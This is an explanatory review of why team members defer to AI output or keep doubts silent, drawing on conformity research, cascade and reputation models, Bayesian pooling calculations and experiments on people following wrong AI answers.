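# Disagreeing with AI in a Team: Deference, Overreliance and Silence

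## What counts as dissent, deference and silence around AI output

Teams now often work from AI output, meaning an answer, prediction, score or recommendation that an AI system has produced. Sometimes one member privately thinks the output is wrong, or may be. Dissent is telling the others about this doubt. Silence is keeping it to oneself, which differs from having no doubt. Deference is dropping one's own answer and adopting the AI's, which people do for good reasons as well as bad ones. Psychologists have studied lone dissenters in human groups since the middle of the last century. Research on AI advice is much newer and deals mostly with people working alone, so few researchers have directly measured silence about AI output.

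Take an analyst in a meeting about a company that her firm may invest in. A chatbot has condensed the company's annual report to a page, and the page puts the debt at $40 million. She read the report last night and remembers $400 million. Her colleagues nod and turn to the next point. An error like this can survive at any of five steps:

1. Nobody notices it. In this version the analyst has not read the report either.
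2. Someone notices but trusts the AI more. The analyst decides that she must have misremembered.
3. Someone doubts the output and says nothing.
4. Someone speaks and the others ignore it. The analyst mentions the $400 million, a colleague answers that the tool is usually right, and the meeting moves on.
5. The team agrees that the output is wrong but cannot override it. Perhaps the firm's software feeds the chatbot's figure straight into the valuation, and nobody in the room has permission to change it.

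When nobody objects, an observer can't tell which of the first three cases has occurred. The common term "automation bias" doesn't separate them much better. It covers both accepting a machine's output without enough checking, as with the unnoticed error, and giving up a correct judgement for it, as with the analyst who talks herself out of what she read.

### Overreliance and under-reliance

Researchers who study AI advice usually score the final decision, with two fractions:

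- Overreliance = wrong AI answers that people accept ÷ all wrong AI answers
- Under-reliance = right AI answers that people reject ÷ all right AI answers

Suppose a team makes ten yes-or-no decisions with AI advice, and the AI is right on seven and wrong on three. The team accepts six of the seven right answers and two of the three wrong ones. Its overreliance is 2/3, or 67%, and its under-reliance is 1/7, or 14%. It makes seven correct decisions (six by following the AI and one by rejecting it), the same number as the AI alone. A team that accepted everything would also get seven right, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two teams, even though the second has overreliance of 100% and under-reliance of zero. With only three wrong AI answers, a single decision changes the overreliance score by 33 percentage points, so scores from small studies can vary widely.

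A team can "accept" an AI's answer by switching to it or by having already reached it independently. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used a common design called the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final prediction. Participants predicted, for instance, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with AI advisors that were right 70% of the time. Comparing the two predictions shows who switched. Suppose that in the ten decisions above, the team had started out right on one of the two AI errors it accepted, and had already made the same mistake itself on the other. Both count as overreliance, but the AI changed the team's answer in only one. A researcher who looked only at cases where the team started out right and the AI was wrong would find two cases and one switch, and would report 50% instead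 of 67%.

Neither figure shows where the failure happened. In one team that scored 67%, nobody may have spotted either error, while in another with the same score, a junior member may have spotted both and told a manager who went ahead anyway. Better checking would help the first team but not the second. When one person decides alone, as in the judge-advisor design, three of the five steps cannot occur, because there are no colleagues to keep a doubt from, nobody to ignore it, and no rule against overriding the AI.

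### Asch's line experiments

The usual starting point for understanding how colleagues influence one another's answers is a set of experiments that did not involve AI. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated one student among six to eight others whom he had secretly coached. Each in turn called out which of three lines matched a standard line. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the coached students all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke. People who do this task alone err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their answers on those 12 rounds. About a quarter of the subjects never went along, while some did nearly every time.

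The size of the majority mattered only up to a point. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but a majority of fifteen had no more effect than three. Unanimity mattered far more. When one other person gave the correct answers, the subjects' errors fell to a fourth of their usual level. Errors also dropped, to 9%, when a dissenter always picked a line even further off than the majority's choice. If that carries over to meetings, the analyst might find it easier to raise the debt figure after a colleague has objected to something else in the summary, even if that objection was wrong.

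Later studies have replicated the result. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%.

The subjects' beliefs are harder to establish. In interviews afterwards, some told Asch that they had quickly concluded they were wrong and the others right. Others suspected that the majority were following the first speaker or had been fooled by an optical illusion, but went along anyway. So subjects who gave the majority's answer may have deferred to it or privately doubted it. Some subjects, often left out of retellings, came to believe the majority was correct but kept dissenting because they thought it their duty to report what they saw.

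One variation in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gets closer to private belief. Fourteen students wrote their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud, and errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate. The writing was not fully private, because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. The remaining errors therefore may not all be real changes of mind. The sample was also small.

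### Informational and normative conformity

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) named the two motives in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to meet other people's expectations, and normative conformity means going along to avoid the discomfort or social penalties of disagreeing. Informational conformity normally ends in private acceptance, according to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*. It would lead the analyst to defer, whereas under normative conformity she would keep her doubt but not voice it.

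To separate the motives, Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task with 101 students under several conditions. Each student faced 24 rounds with a wrong majority. Students who sat face to face went along with the majority 7.08 times on average. Those who sat behind partitions and answered with a button still did so 5.92 times, which suggests that a good part of the effect was informational. Many of them had not grasped that they were anonymous, though, so some social pressure probably remained. In another condition, the experimenters kept the partitions but told each group of four that it was a team, competing with other teams for theatre tickets that would go to those with the fewest errors. Conforming errors rose to 12.47 even though the prize rewarded accuracy, apparently because the students now had teammates. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation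 to the others.

Deutsch and Gerard also imagined someone who judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument, infallible in his experience, gives a different answer. He might well change his mind, but this "could hardly be called a normative influence". It is unclear whether this holds for chatbots that talk like people; Tsuchiya and Baba describe the evidence on conformity to non-human agents as mixed. In a team, however, people can face social pressure even if the AI exerts none, because once their colleagues have accepted its figure, disagreeing with the AI means disagreeing with them.

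### Why a doubt can stay private

Asch's subjects had to call out an answer, but a doubter in a meeting can keep quiet. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann built a theory of public opinion on that possibility in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). She proposed that people fear isolation and constantly estimate which views are gaining ground. Those who think their side is losing speak less. Others then hear that side less often, judge it weaker than it is, and fall silent in turn. She tested this by asking West Germans to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would join a conversation on a controversial topic. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 53% of those who welcomed the prospect said they would talk about it, compared with 28% of those who thought it a danger, even though the worried group was larger. On two other topics, the losing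 side was at least as willing to talk as the majority, which she attributed to a hard core of people who no longer mind isolation.

These answers are about an imaginary train, and the general effect is small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceive for their political opinion and whether they express it. The correlation was 0.34 when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues they experience directly. A work team is arguably closer to that setting than to a train compartment, but a political opinion is a poor comparison for a debt figure that anyone can look up.

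Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt something but each supposes that the others accept it. Unlike Noelle-Neumann's spiral, it requires people to misjudge the majority view. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz, who surveyed American students around 1930. Most white fraternity members told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they voted to exclude them, believing that their own view was in the minority. The review also describes a confused student who keeps his hand down in class for fear of asking something stupid, sees no other hands up, and concludes that everyone else has understood.

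Something similar happens among outside directors, whose job is to object. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, argued that when a firm does badly, its outside directors underestimate how many fellow directors share their worries about its strategy. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors of more than 200 companies and found that directors tend to keep such doubts to themselves if nobody else voices any.

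To find out whether team members misjudge each other's trust in AI output, a researcher has to ask each member how accurate they think the output is and how accurate they think the others consider it. Together, the answers make up the team's shared belief in AI accuracy. For example, five people might each think a chatbot's figure has a 50% chance of being right, but believe the other four put it at 90%. A survey with only the first question would show that the team is sceptical, but not why nobody speaks up.

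Someone who has doubts and reads her colleagues correctly may still worry about how they will react. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or raising a doubt. In earlier hospital research, a nurse told the management scholar Amy Edmondson that nobody in that nurse's team was afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error. A nurse in another team at the same hospital told her, "You get put on trial!" Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, then studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more of what she called learning behaviour, which includes asking for help and talking about errors. She had also expected confidence in the team's abilities to matter, since people might not bother to speak if they thought the team could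 do nothing with the information. But confidence had no association with learning behaviour once she accounted for psychological safety. She warned that friendliness is no substitute for psychological safety, because close-knit groups can be less willing to disagree. Her study is correlational, and we cannot tell from a team's level of safety how many doubts its members had on a given day.

### Hidden profile tasks

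People can also leave a doubt unspoken without being afraid. In a hidden profile task, the group finds the best answer only if members share facts that each of them holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives the example of three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B. Everyone knows all four facts for B, but each person knows only three for A, one that everyone knows and two that nobody else does. Each person therefore prefers B, although the group as a whole has more facts for A.

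In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. In the groups where the researchers had split up the information, each member read only two of the eight. Members could have recovered all the information by sharing what they had read, but the groups mostly settled on whichever candidate had the most support at the start. Stasser and Titus had predicted this because a fact that everyone knows has more chances of coming up, and because people argue for what they already favour.

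The analyst's meeting has the same structure. Everyone has read the chatbot's page but only she has read the report, so the discussion will tend to stay on what the page covers. The method is useful because the researcher hands out the facts and so knows who held which ones. However, a member who never mentions a fact may have forgotten it or thought it unimportant. Strictly speaking, this is silence only if the member also had a doubt and withheld both the doubt and the fact.

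### What each kind of evidence can observe

| Kind of evidence | Private belief | Public statement | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with AI advice | First answer, given before the advice | None, as there is no audience | Yes |
| Asch's line task | Partly, through interviews or written answers | Yes, but subjects cannot stay silent | No joint decision |
| Hidden profile task | Facts known by design; preferences if asked | Yes, if someone records the talk | Yes |
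| Survey | As respondents report it | What people say they did or would do | Rarely |
| Workplace observation | Only through interviews | Yes, while the observer is there | Often |
| Inquiry or incident record | Mostly from later testimony | What somebody wrote down or remembers | Yes |

To measure silence, a researcher needs to record each person's doubts before the discussion, make sure that person has a real chance to speak, and record what they say. If 20 people have a recorded doubt and 12 of them raise it, the rate of silence is 8 in 20, or 40%.

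Recording the doubt may change what people do with it, however. Deutsch and Gerard asked some of their face-to-face students to write down their own answer before hearing the others, on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect. Conforming errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67. Participants in judge-advisor experiments also give their own answer first, so they may hold on to it more firmly than a team that opens the chatbot's summary with no answer of its own. If so, these experiments underestimate overreliance in ordinary work.

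## Theory: why one doubter may defer and what the group loses

A team member may reason well in deferring to an AI and still leave her team worse off. Suppose a team of five must choose between two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each member working alone picks the right one 70% of the time, and the AI does so 80% of the time. All six err independently, so one being wrong doesn't change the chance that any of the others are.

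Suppose the AI answers A and one member thinks the answer is B. The probability that the AI is right and she is wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that she is right and the AI is wrong is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Their disagreement rules out the cases in which both are right or both are wrong, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the AI is right is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63.

If she had to decide alone, she should go with the AI. But her disagreement has lowered the AI's chance of being right from 80% to 63%. Her colleagues would want to know that, and they won't find out if she simply adopts the AI's answer.

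### What the group loses

If all five reason this way, the team always adopts the AI's answer and is right 80% of the time. It would do better to ignore the AI and take a majority vote, which would be right 83.7% of the time (all five members are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four 36.0% and exactly three 30.9%).

That figure averages over close and lopsided votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right as 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each voter's accuracy, q is 1 − p and d is the margin. For this team, a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member, because two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one. A 4–1 majority is right 92.7% of the time and a unanimous team 98.6%.

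The best way to combine all six judgements is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). Each member gets a weight of 0.85 and the AI gets 1.39, so the AI counts for about 1.6 members. When three members disagree with the AI and two agree, the net weight against it is only one member, so the team should follow the AI. When four disagree and one agrees, the net weight is three members, or 2.54, so the team should overrule it. Under this rule, the team overrules the AI in 13% of decisions and is right in about four out of five of them. Its overall accuracy rises to 88.1%.

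If the team wrongly believes that the AI is 95% accurate, the AI's weight becomes 2.94. This is more than three members' combined weight, so the team overrules the AI only when all five members disagree with it. The team's accuracy falls to 83.2%, slightly below what the five would achieve without the AI.

| How the team decides | AI overruled when | Team is right | Overreliance | Under-reliance |
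|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defers | Never | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Majority vote without the AI | At least three disagree | 83.7% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Pooling, AI's accuracy known | At least four disagree | 88.1% | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| Pooling, AI believed 95% accurate | All five disagree | 83.2% | 83.2% | 0.2% |

Moderately overestimating the AI's accuracy does no harm here, because any belief between 70% and 92.7% leads to the same four-out-of-five rule. If the team believes the AI is more than 98.6% accurate, even five objections cannot outweigh it, and the team's accuracy returns to 80%. The best rule still accepts almost half of the AI's errors, so a high overreliance score doesn't by itself show that a team is pooling its judgements badly.

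### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent. Suppose that in one case out of ten a misleading document fools all six, that errors are otherwise independent, and that everyone's overall accuracy is unchanged. Someone who disagrees with the AI should now put the probability that it is right at 0.70 instead of 0.63, and pooled judgments are right 86.1% of the time instead of 88.1%. The effect on unanimous answers is larger. When the team and the AI all agree, they are right 69% of the time, compared with 99.6% when all errors are independent.

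Members can also share errors that the AI does not make, perhaps because they all read the same outdated report. If, in the extreme case, all five always think alike, they count as one opinion. The AI would then still have a 63% chance of being right when the whole team disagrees with it.

Members who formed their views by asking the chatbot are in a worse position, because their agreement with it may only repeat what it told them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models a related loop, in which an AI condenses a population's current beliefs into one signal and feeds it back to them. In the model, the AI worsens learning if the population's eventual consensus is further from the average of everyone's original information than it would have been without the AI.

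### Reporting a doubt is not the same as overruling the AI

Pooling works only if members share their own answers with the team. The doubter can report hers without believing that the AI is wrong. Someone at 63% should say, "The AI is probably right, but I got B."

If one objection were enough to overrule the AI, this team of five would be right only 33.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because at least one member is usually mistaken. Members should therefore feel free to report doubts, but the team should rarely overrule the AI.

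One report can also change how the next doubter reasons. Suppose the first member to speak says she got B, and the second privately got B too. The second member now has two judgements against the AI, and so puts its chance of being right at 42%. If the first had kept quiet, the second would have left that chance at 63% and deferred.

### The decision to speak

Speaking up has costs, such as delay, awkwardness or looking incompetent (later experiments measure some of the reputational ones). In a simple calculation, a doubter speaks if

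h × g × V > c

where h is the chance that the team takes her report into account, g is how much a report that counts raises the team's chance of being right, V is the value of a right decision over a wrong one, and c is the cost of speaking.

The value of g depends on what her colleagues do. Assume the team follows the four-out-of-five rule and treats silence as agreement with the AI. If every other doubter speaks, her report changes the team's decision only when exactly three of her four colleagues also disagree with the AI. She should put the chance of this at 20%. In that case the AI has only a 24% chance of being right, so overruling it raises the team's chance from 24% to 76%, a gain of 52 points. This gives g = 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.104.

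Suppose a right decision is worth 100 units, speaking has a downside of 3 units, and her chance of being heard is one half. The expected benefit of speaking is 0.5 × 0.104 × 100 = 5.2, so she speaks. If she expects only half of the other doubters to speak, g falls from 0.104 to 0.034 and the benefit to 1.7, so she stays silent. If she expects none of them to speak, the benefit is zero. The same five people, with the same doubts and downsides, can therefore get into the habit of either speaking or staying silent.

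Mistaken beliefs about colleagues can produce the second habit. Suppose each member correctly thinks the AI is 80% accurate but thinks the other four believe it is 99% accurate. Colleagues who believed that would not change their minds even after five objections, so each doubter sees no benefit in speaking and stays quiet if speaking has any downside at all. This is pluralistic ignorance, and it does the most damage when doubt is most widespread. In 3.6% of decisions, all five members privately disagree with the AI, yet the group accepts its answer, which then has about a 5% chance of being right.

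Colleagues' silence can also lead a doubter to defer sincerely. If she assumes that four quiet colleagues each independently agree with the AI, she should raise her estimate that the AI is right from 63% to 98%. If a researcher asked her after the meeting, she would report hardly any doubt.

### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes a version of this problem in which 100 people choose between two restaurants. Prior odds favour restaurant A, 51 to 49. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. By chance, the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes in. The second person infers that tip, sees that it cancels out her own, and follows the prior odds to A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. The same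 is true of everyone after that, and all 100 end up in A. If the second person had followed her own tip, everyone after her would have gone to B. Banerjee calls the harm she does to those behind her a "herd externality". He shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Some remedies that researchers have tried with AI draw on the same idea.

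Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade begins when what someone infers from earlier choices outweighs her own information, so her best choice no longer depends on it. From then on, people learn nothing new from each choice, so everyone who follows is in the same position. If people are each right 70% of the time, the model's formula implies that a long queue settles on the wrong option about a quarter of the time, even though its members together have more than enough information to choose correctly.

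They also show that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else follows. The five-member team is in this situation when the AI answers first. If the AI answers A, the first member endorses A even if she thinks B. The second member can't tell what she thought, so he also endorses A even if he thinks B, and the rest do the same. After five endorsements, the team still has only the evidence that the AI's answer provided.

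Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this case for social media in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. Each user sees an AI's verdict on whether a news story is true, along with earlier users' judgements. If the AI is at least as accurate as a user's private impression, a rational first user follows it, and so does everyone after her. If the AI is less accurate, early users act on their own impressions, which can correct a wrong verdict but can also overturn a right one.

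A slightly better AI can make a team much worse. Suppose the five members answer in turn and each sees the earlier answers. If an AI that is right 71% of the time goes first, all five copy it and are also right 71% of the time. If the AI is right only 69% of the time, the first member answers for herself, later members learn from her answer, and the fifth is right about 80% of the time.

These models assume that people see one another's choices but not their reasons, whereas team members can talk. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that when later people can also see earlier people's private information, enough contrary evidence will eventually reverse a wrong consensus. Even when people see only choices, a cascade is fragile because it rests on the information of the first few people, however many have joined since. A new public signal can break it, even if that signal is less informative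 than one person's private information. This suggests that a single spoken doubt could matter more than the number of people who have already agreed.

### Wanting to match colleagues

In a cascade, people care only about being right. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, asked what happens when they also want to be close to what others choose. Everyone estimates some unknown quantity from a public signal, which all of them see, and a private signal of their own. Let α be the precision of the public signal (the inverse of its error variance), β the precision of each private one, and r, between 0 and 1, the strength of the wish to match others. In equilibrium, each person gives the public signal a weight of

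α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the public and private signals are equally precise, the weight on the public signal is 1/2 when people have no wish to match each other and 2/3 when r = 0.5. The public signal gets the extra weight because it is also the best guide to others' choices. With the same precisions, a person's private signal gets half the weight in her estimate of the quantity, a quarter in her guess at the others' average estimate, and an eighth in her guess at what they think that average is. If the public signal is an AI's figure, a member trying to anticipate her colleagues will lean towards it even if she trusts it no more than her own signal.

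Morris and Shin are best known for concluding that a more precise public signal can leave people worse off. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, objected that their model favours transparency. In their formula, added precision does harm only if r exceeds 0.5 and each person's private signal is more than eight times as precise as the public one. An AI that is more accurate than any member fails the second condition by a wide margin.

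A variation they discuss fits teams better. Suppose the goal is for the group's average estimate to be as close as possible to the truth. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, but an error in the public signal does not. With five people and equally precise signals, the public signal should get a weight of only 1/6. If members who want to match one another give it 2/3, the expected squared error of their average is more than twice what it would be if they ignored the public signal.

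### Reputation and blame

People may also follow others to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore "substantive private information" because they worry about their reputation in the labour market.

Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers receive informative private signals and the rest receive noise, but no manager knows which kind he is. The model's key assumption is that smart managers tend to receive the same signal, even when it is misleading. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one of the two isn't smart, while a shared mistake may just be bad luck. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simple version in which two smart managers always receive the same signal. Suppose half of all managers are smart, and smart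 managers' signals are correct 80% of the time. The first manager declines to invest, and the second has a good signal. If the market assumed that the second manager was following his own signal, he would have an expected 33% chance of being thought smart if he invested and 56% if he declined. He therefore declines too, and the market learns nothing from his choice.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this kind of herding generally arises even when smart managers' signals are independent, so the key assumption is mostly unnecessary. The argument is therefore easier to apply to AI, whose errors may have little in common with those of a good analyst.

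Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, include blame in a model of AI advice. Their decision-maker wants to be right but, whatever she decides, prefers the AI to be wrong. If she is wrong too, they share the blame, and if she is right, she has beaten it. To apply this to a member of the five-person team who decides alone, suppose a right decision is worth 1, an error shared with the AI −1 and an error made against its advice −3. She is right 70% of the time, yet she will follow any AI that is right more than 54% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises from just below 54% to just above it, hers drops from 70% to 54%. Lagziel and Tsodikovich prove more generally that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions in this way.

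The effect reverses if being right against the AI earns enough credit. The doubter will then overrule it even when she thinks it is probably right. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) derives such behaviour from career concerns. In its model, relying on an algorithm signals low ability, so a worker overrides it too often, and his forecasts when he does so are often less accurate than the algorithm's. Theory alone cannot settle whether reputation makes people defer to AI or resist it, because that depends on whether an organisation punishes lone errors more than it rewards independent judgement.

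### How people depart from the models

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) notes that social-learning research has rarely dealt with reliance on AI. Real people follow the AI less readily than the rational agents in these models. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with the help of an AI that was more accurate than they were. A rational user would have copied the AI at once. The average participant gave the AI's verdict less weight than their own impression, but as much as the judgements of three to six other people. Most participants would never follow the AI's verdict alone, but a minority did so immediately.

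*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people respond too little to AI predictions, in an experiment where participants checked whether statements were true. They gave the predictions about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Neither study measured silence, because participants in the first had to give a judgement and those in the second worked alone.

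Overconfidence of this kind makes an individual less accurate, but it could help a group, for the same reason that the diners in Banerjee's queue would have done better if the second one had trusted her own tip. It helps only if people say what they think, and someone who is quite sure that the AI is wrong can still decide that speaking up is more trouble than it is worth.

The calculations for the five-member team also assume that members know how accurate everyone is and that their own accuracy stays at 70% whatever the AI does. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, although this made their own judgements only slightly less precise. If members' effort fell enough to lower their accuracy to 60%, the team would be right only 80.7% of the time even with perfect pooling, barely better than the AI alone.

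## Experiments on individuals: following AI answers that are wrong

In the models of cascades and reputation, people defer because of what they infer from colleagues or because they fear what others will think of them. But people also follow wrong AI answers when they work alone. If the analyst abandons her $400 million figure while reading the chatbot's answer at her desk, she will have no doubt left to raise at the meeting.

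Researchers give people AI answers that the researchers know to be wrong, and count how often people adopt them. The experiments below measure agreement with an AI or obedience to it, but not silence.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

Results are easiest to interpret when the task is one that people hardly ever get wrong on their own. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small paid jobs online. The workers classified images, a task people could do perfectly without help, yet a substantial share followed a wrong AI recommendation when they saw one. In an earlier version with three studies and 1,085 workers, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), workers followed wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. For the four studies in the 2025 version, Zalmanson's laboratory, AIMLAB, reports that 19%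 to 26.5% of participants did so. Since the upper figure is the same, one of the two summaries may have the unit wrong.

On either count, most of the wrong advice failed to persuade participants. People went along with Asch's unanimous majorities more often, in 36.8% of answers. However, a panel of several AI advisers is more comparable to those majorities than a single AI is.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes a similar pattern. Participants classified samples with varying proportions of dark and light cells. They made almost no errors except on the one kind of sample where the AI misled them.

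On tasks this easy, we can blame nearly every error on the AI, but on harder tasks people also make mistakes without it. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random and with a short explanation each time.

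Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with handing over one step of a problem, as people do with a calculator. The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's answers, because many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it.

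Random assignment allows a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where its advice was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where people didn't open it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they did (14.3 / 0.528). The assumption is plausible because, in the second experiment, people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without one. So wrong advice caused the error in roughly a third of the cases where people followed it, and in the rest they would probably have been wrong anyway.

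People did slightly better overall with the chatbot than without it, at about 51% against 46%, because it was right about half the time and they gained more from its right answers than they lost from its wrong ones.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an AI's answer but has no better one can still say in a meeting that she isn't sure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI makes people less willing to admit uncertainty on a questionnaire.

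Across five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always answered the questions wrong. Stronger models often got most of them right. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

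In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so in the second experiment the researchers showed wrong answers they had recorded earlier. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside each question without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake, people declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. This experiment is the closest to the analyst's meeting, where everybody has the chatbot's page in front of them whether they want it or not.

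People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, with 812 participants, those with neither AI nor payment got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100. Those with AI got 10% right and rated their confidence at 75.9. Some of the difference in confidence arises because people also gave a rating when they declined to answer, presumably a low one. But people without AI declined only 17% of the questions. Even if they had rated their confidence at zero each time they declined, their average on the questions they answered would be about 36, less than half the figure for people with AI.

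Shaw and Nave found a smaller increase, from 65% to 77%. Confidence didn't reliably fall among participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

The lost right answers matter more for teams than the lost "I don't know"s. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so those with AI should also have been able to answer about 28% of the questions correctly. That means about 18 in every 100 questions went from right to wrong. The researchers didn't record first answers, so we can't tell whether people dropped an answer they had in mind or never tried to remember one.

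Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants who did not know the films had little way of telling that. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore made money on average if the chance of being right was above 50%, and the paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. Given that confidence, most were right to answer, but they were far too confident, since their answers were correct only 17% of the time.

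### Payment, feedback and higher stakes

Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people decline more often, and AI to weaken this effect. To test this properly, they ran a fourth experiment with 843 people, showing a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is the remainder.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
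| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people decline somewhat more often, but by a similar amount with and without AI, so the prediction failed. People with AI also consulted it less when money was at stake (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. At 10 cents a question, paid participants lost an average of about 36 cents each with AI and about 3 cents without it.

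Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback in their third experiment. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This half rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the experiment changed payment and feedback together, it can't show which of them helped.

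The improvement is less impressive given that payment and feedback also made people better at the puzzles without the chatbot. On the one puzzle everyone attempted alone, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, it rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Without payment and feedback, people were therefore 12 points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than alone, and with them, 19 points less accurate. These gaps are rough because each person attempted only one puzzle alone.

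Liel and Zalmanson found that workers followed wrong AI advice less when they thought their decisions had large real-world effects. The importance of a decision may therefore reduce overreliance, as money does. That is mildly encouraging for hospitals or investment firms, though people at work also get used to decisions that once felt important.

### Advice from an AI and advice from a person

People may follow wrong advice from anyone, so researchers test whether the AI matters by showing everyone the same advice and changing only the stated source. In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), their first report on this work, Liel and Zalmanson found that misleading advice persuaded workers strongly when it appeared to come from an AI, even compared with advice that appeared to come from a crowd. The 2023 version reports that workers conformed more to an AI than to people who made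 identical recommendations.

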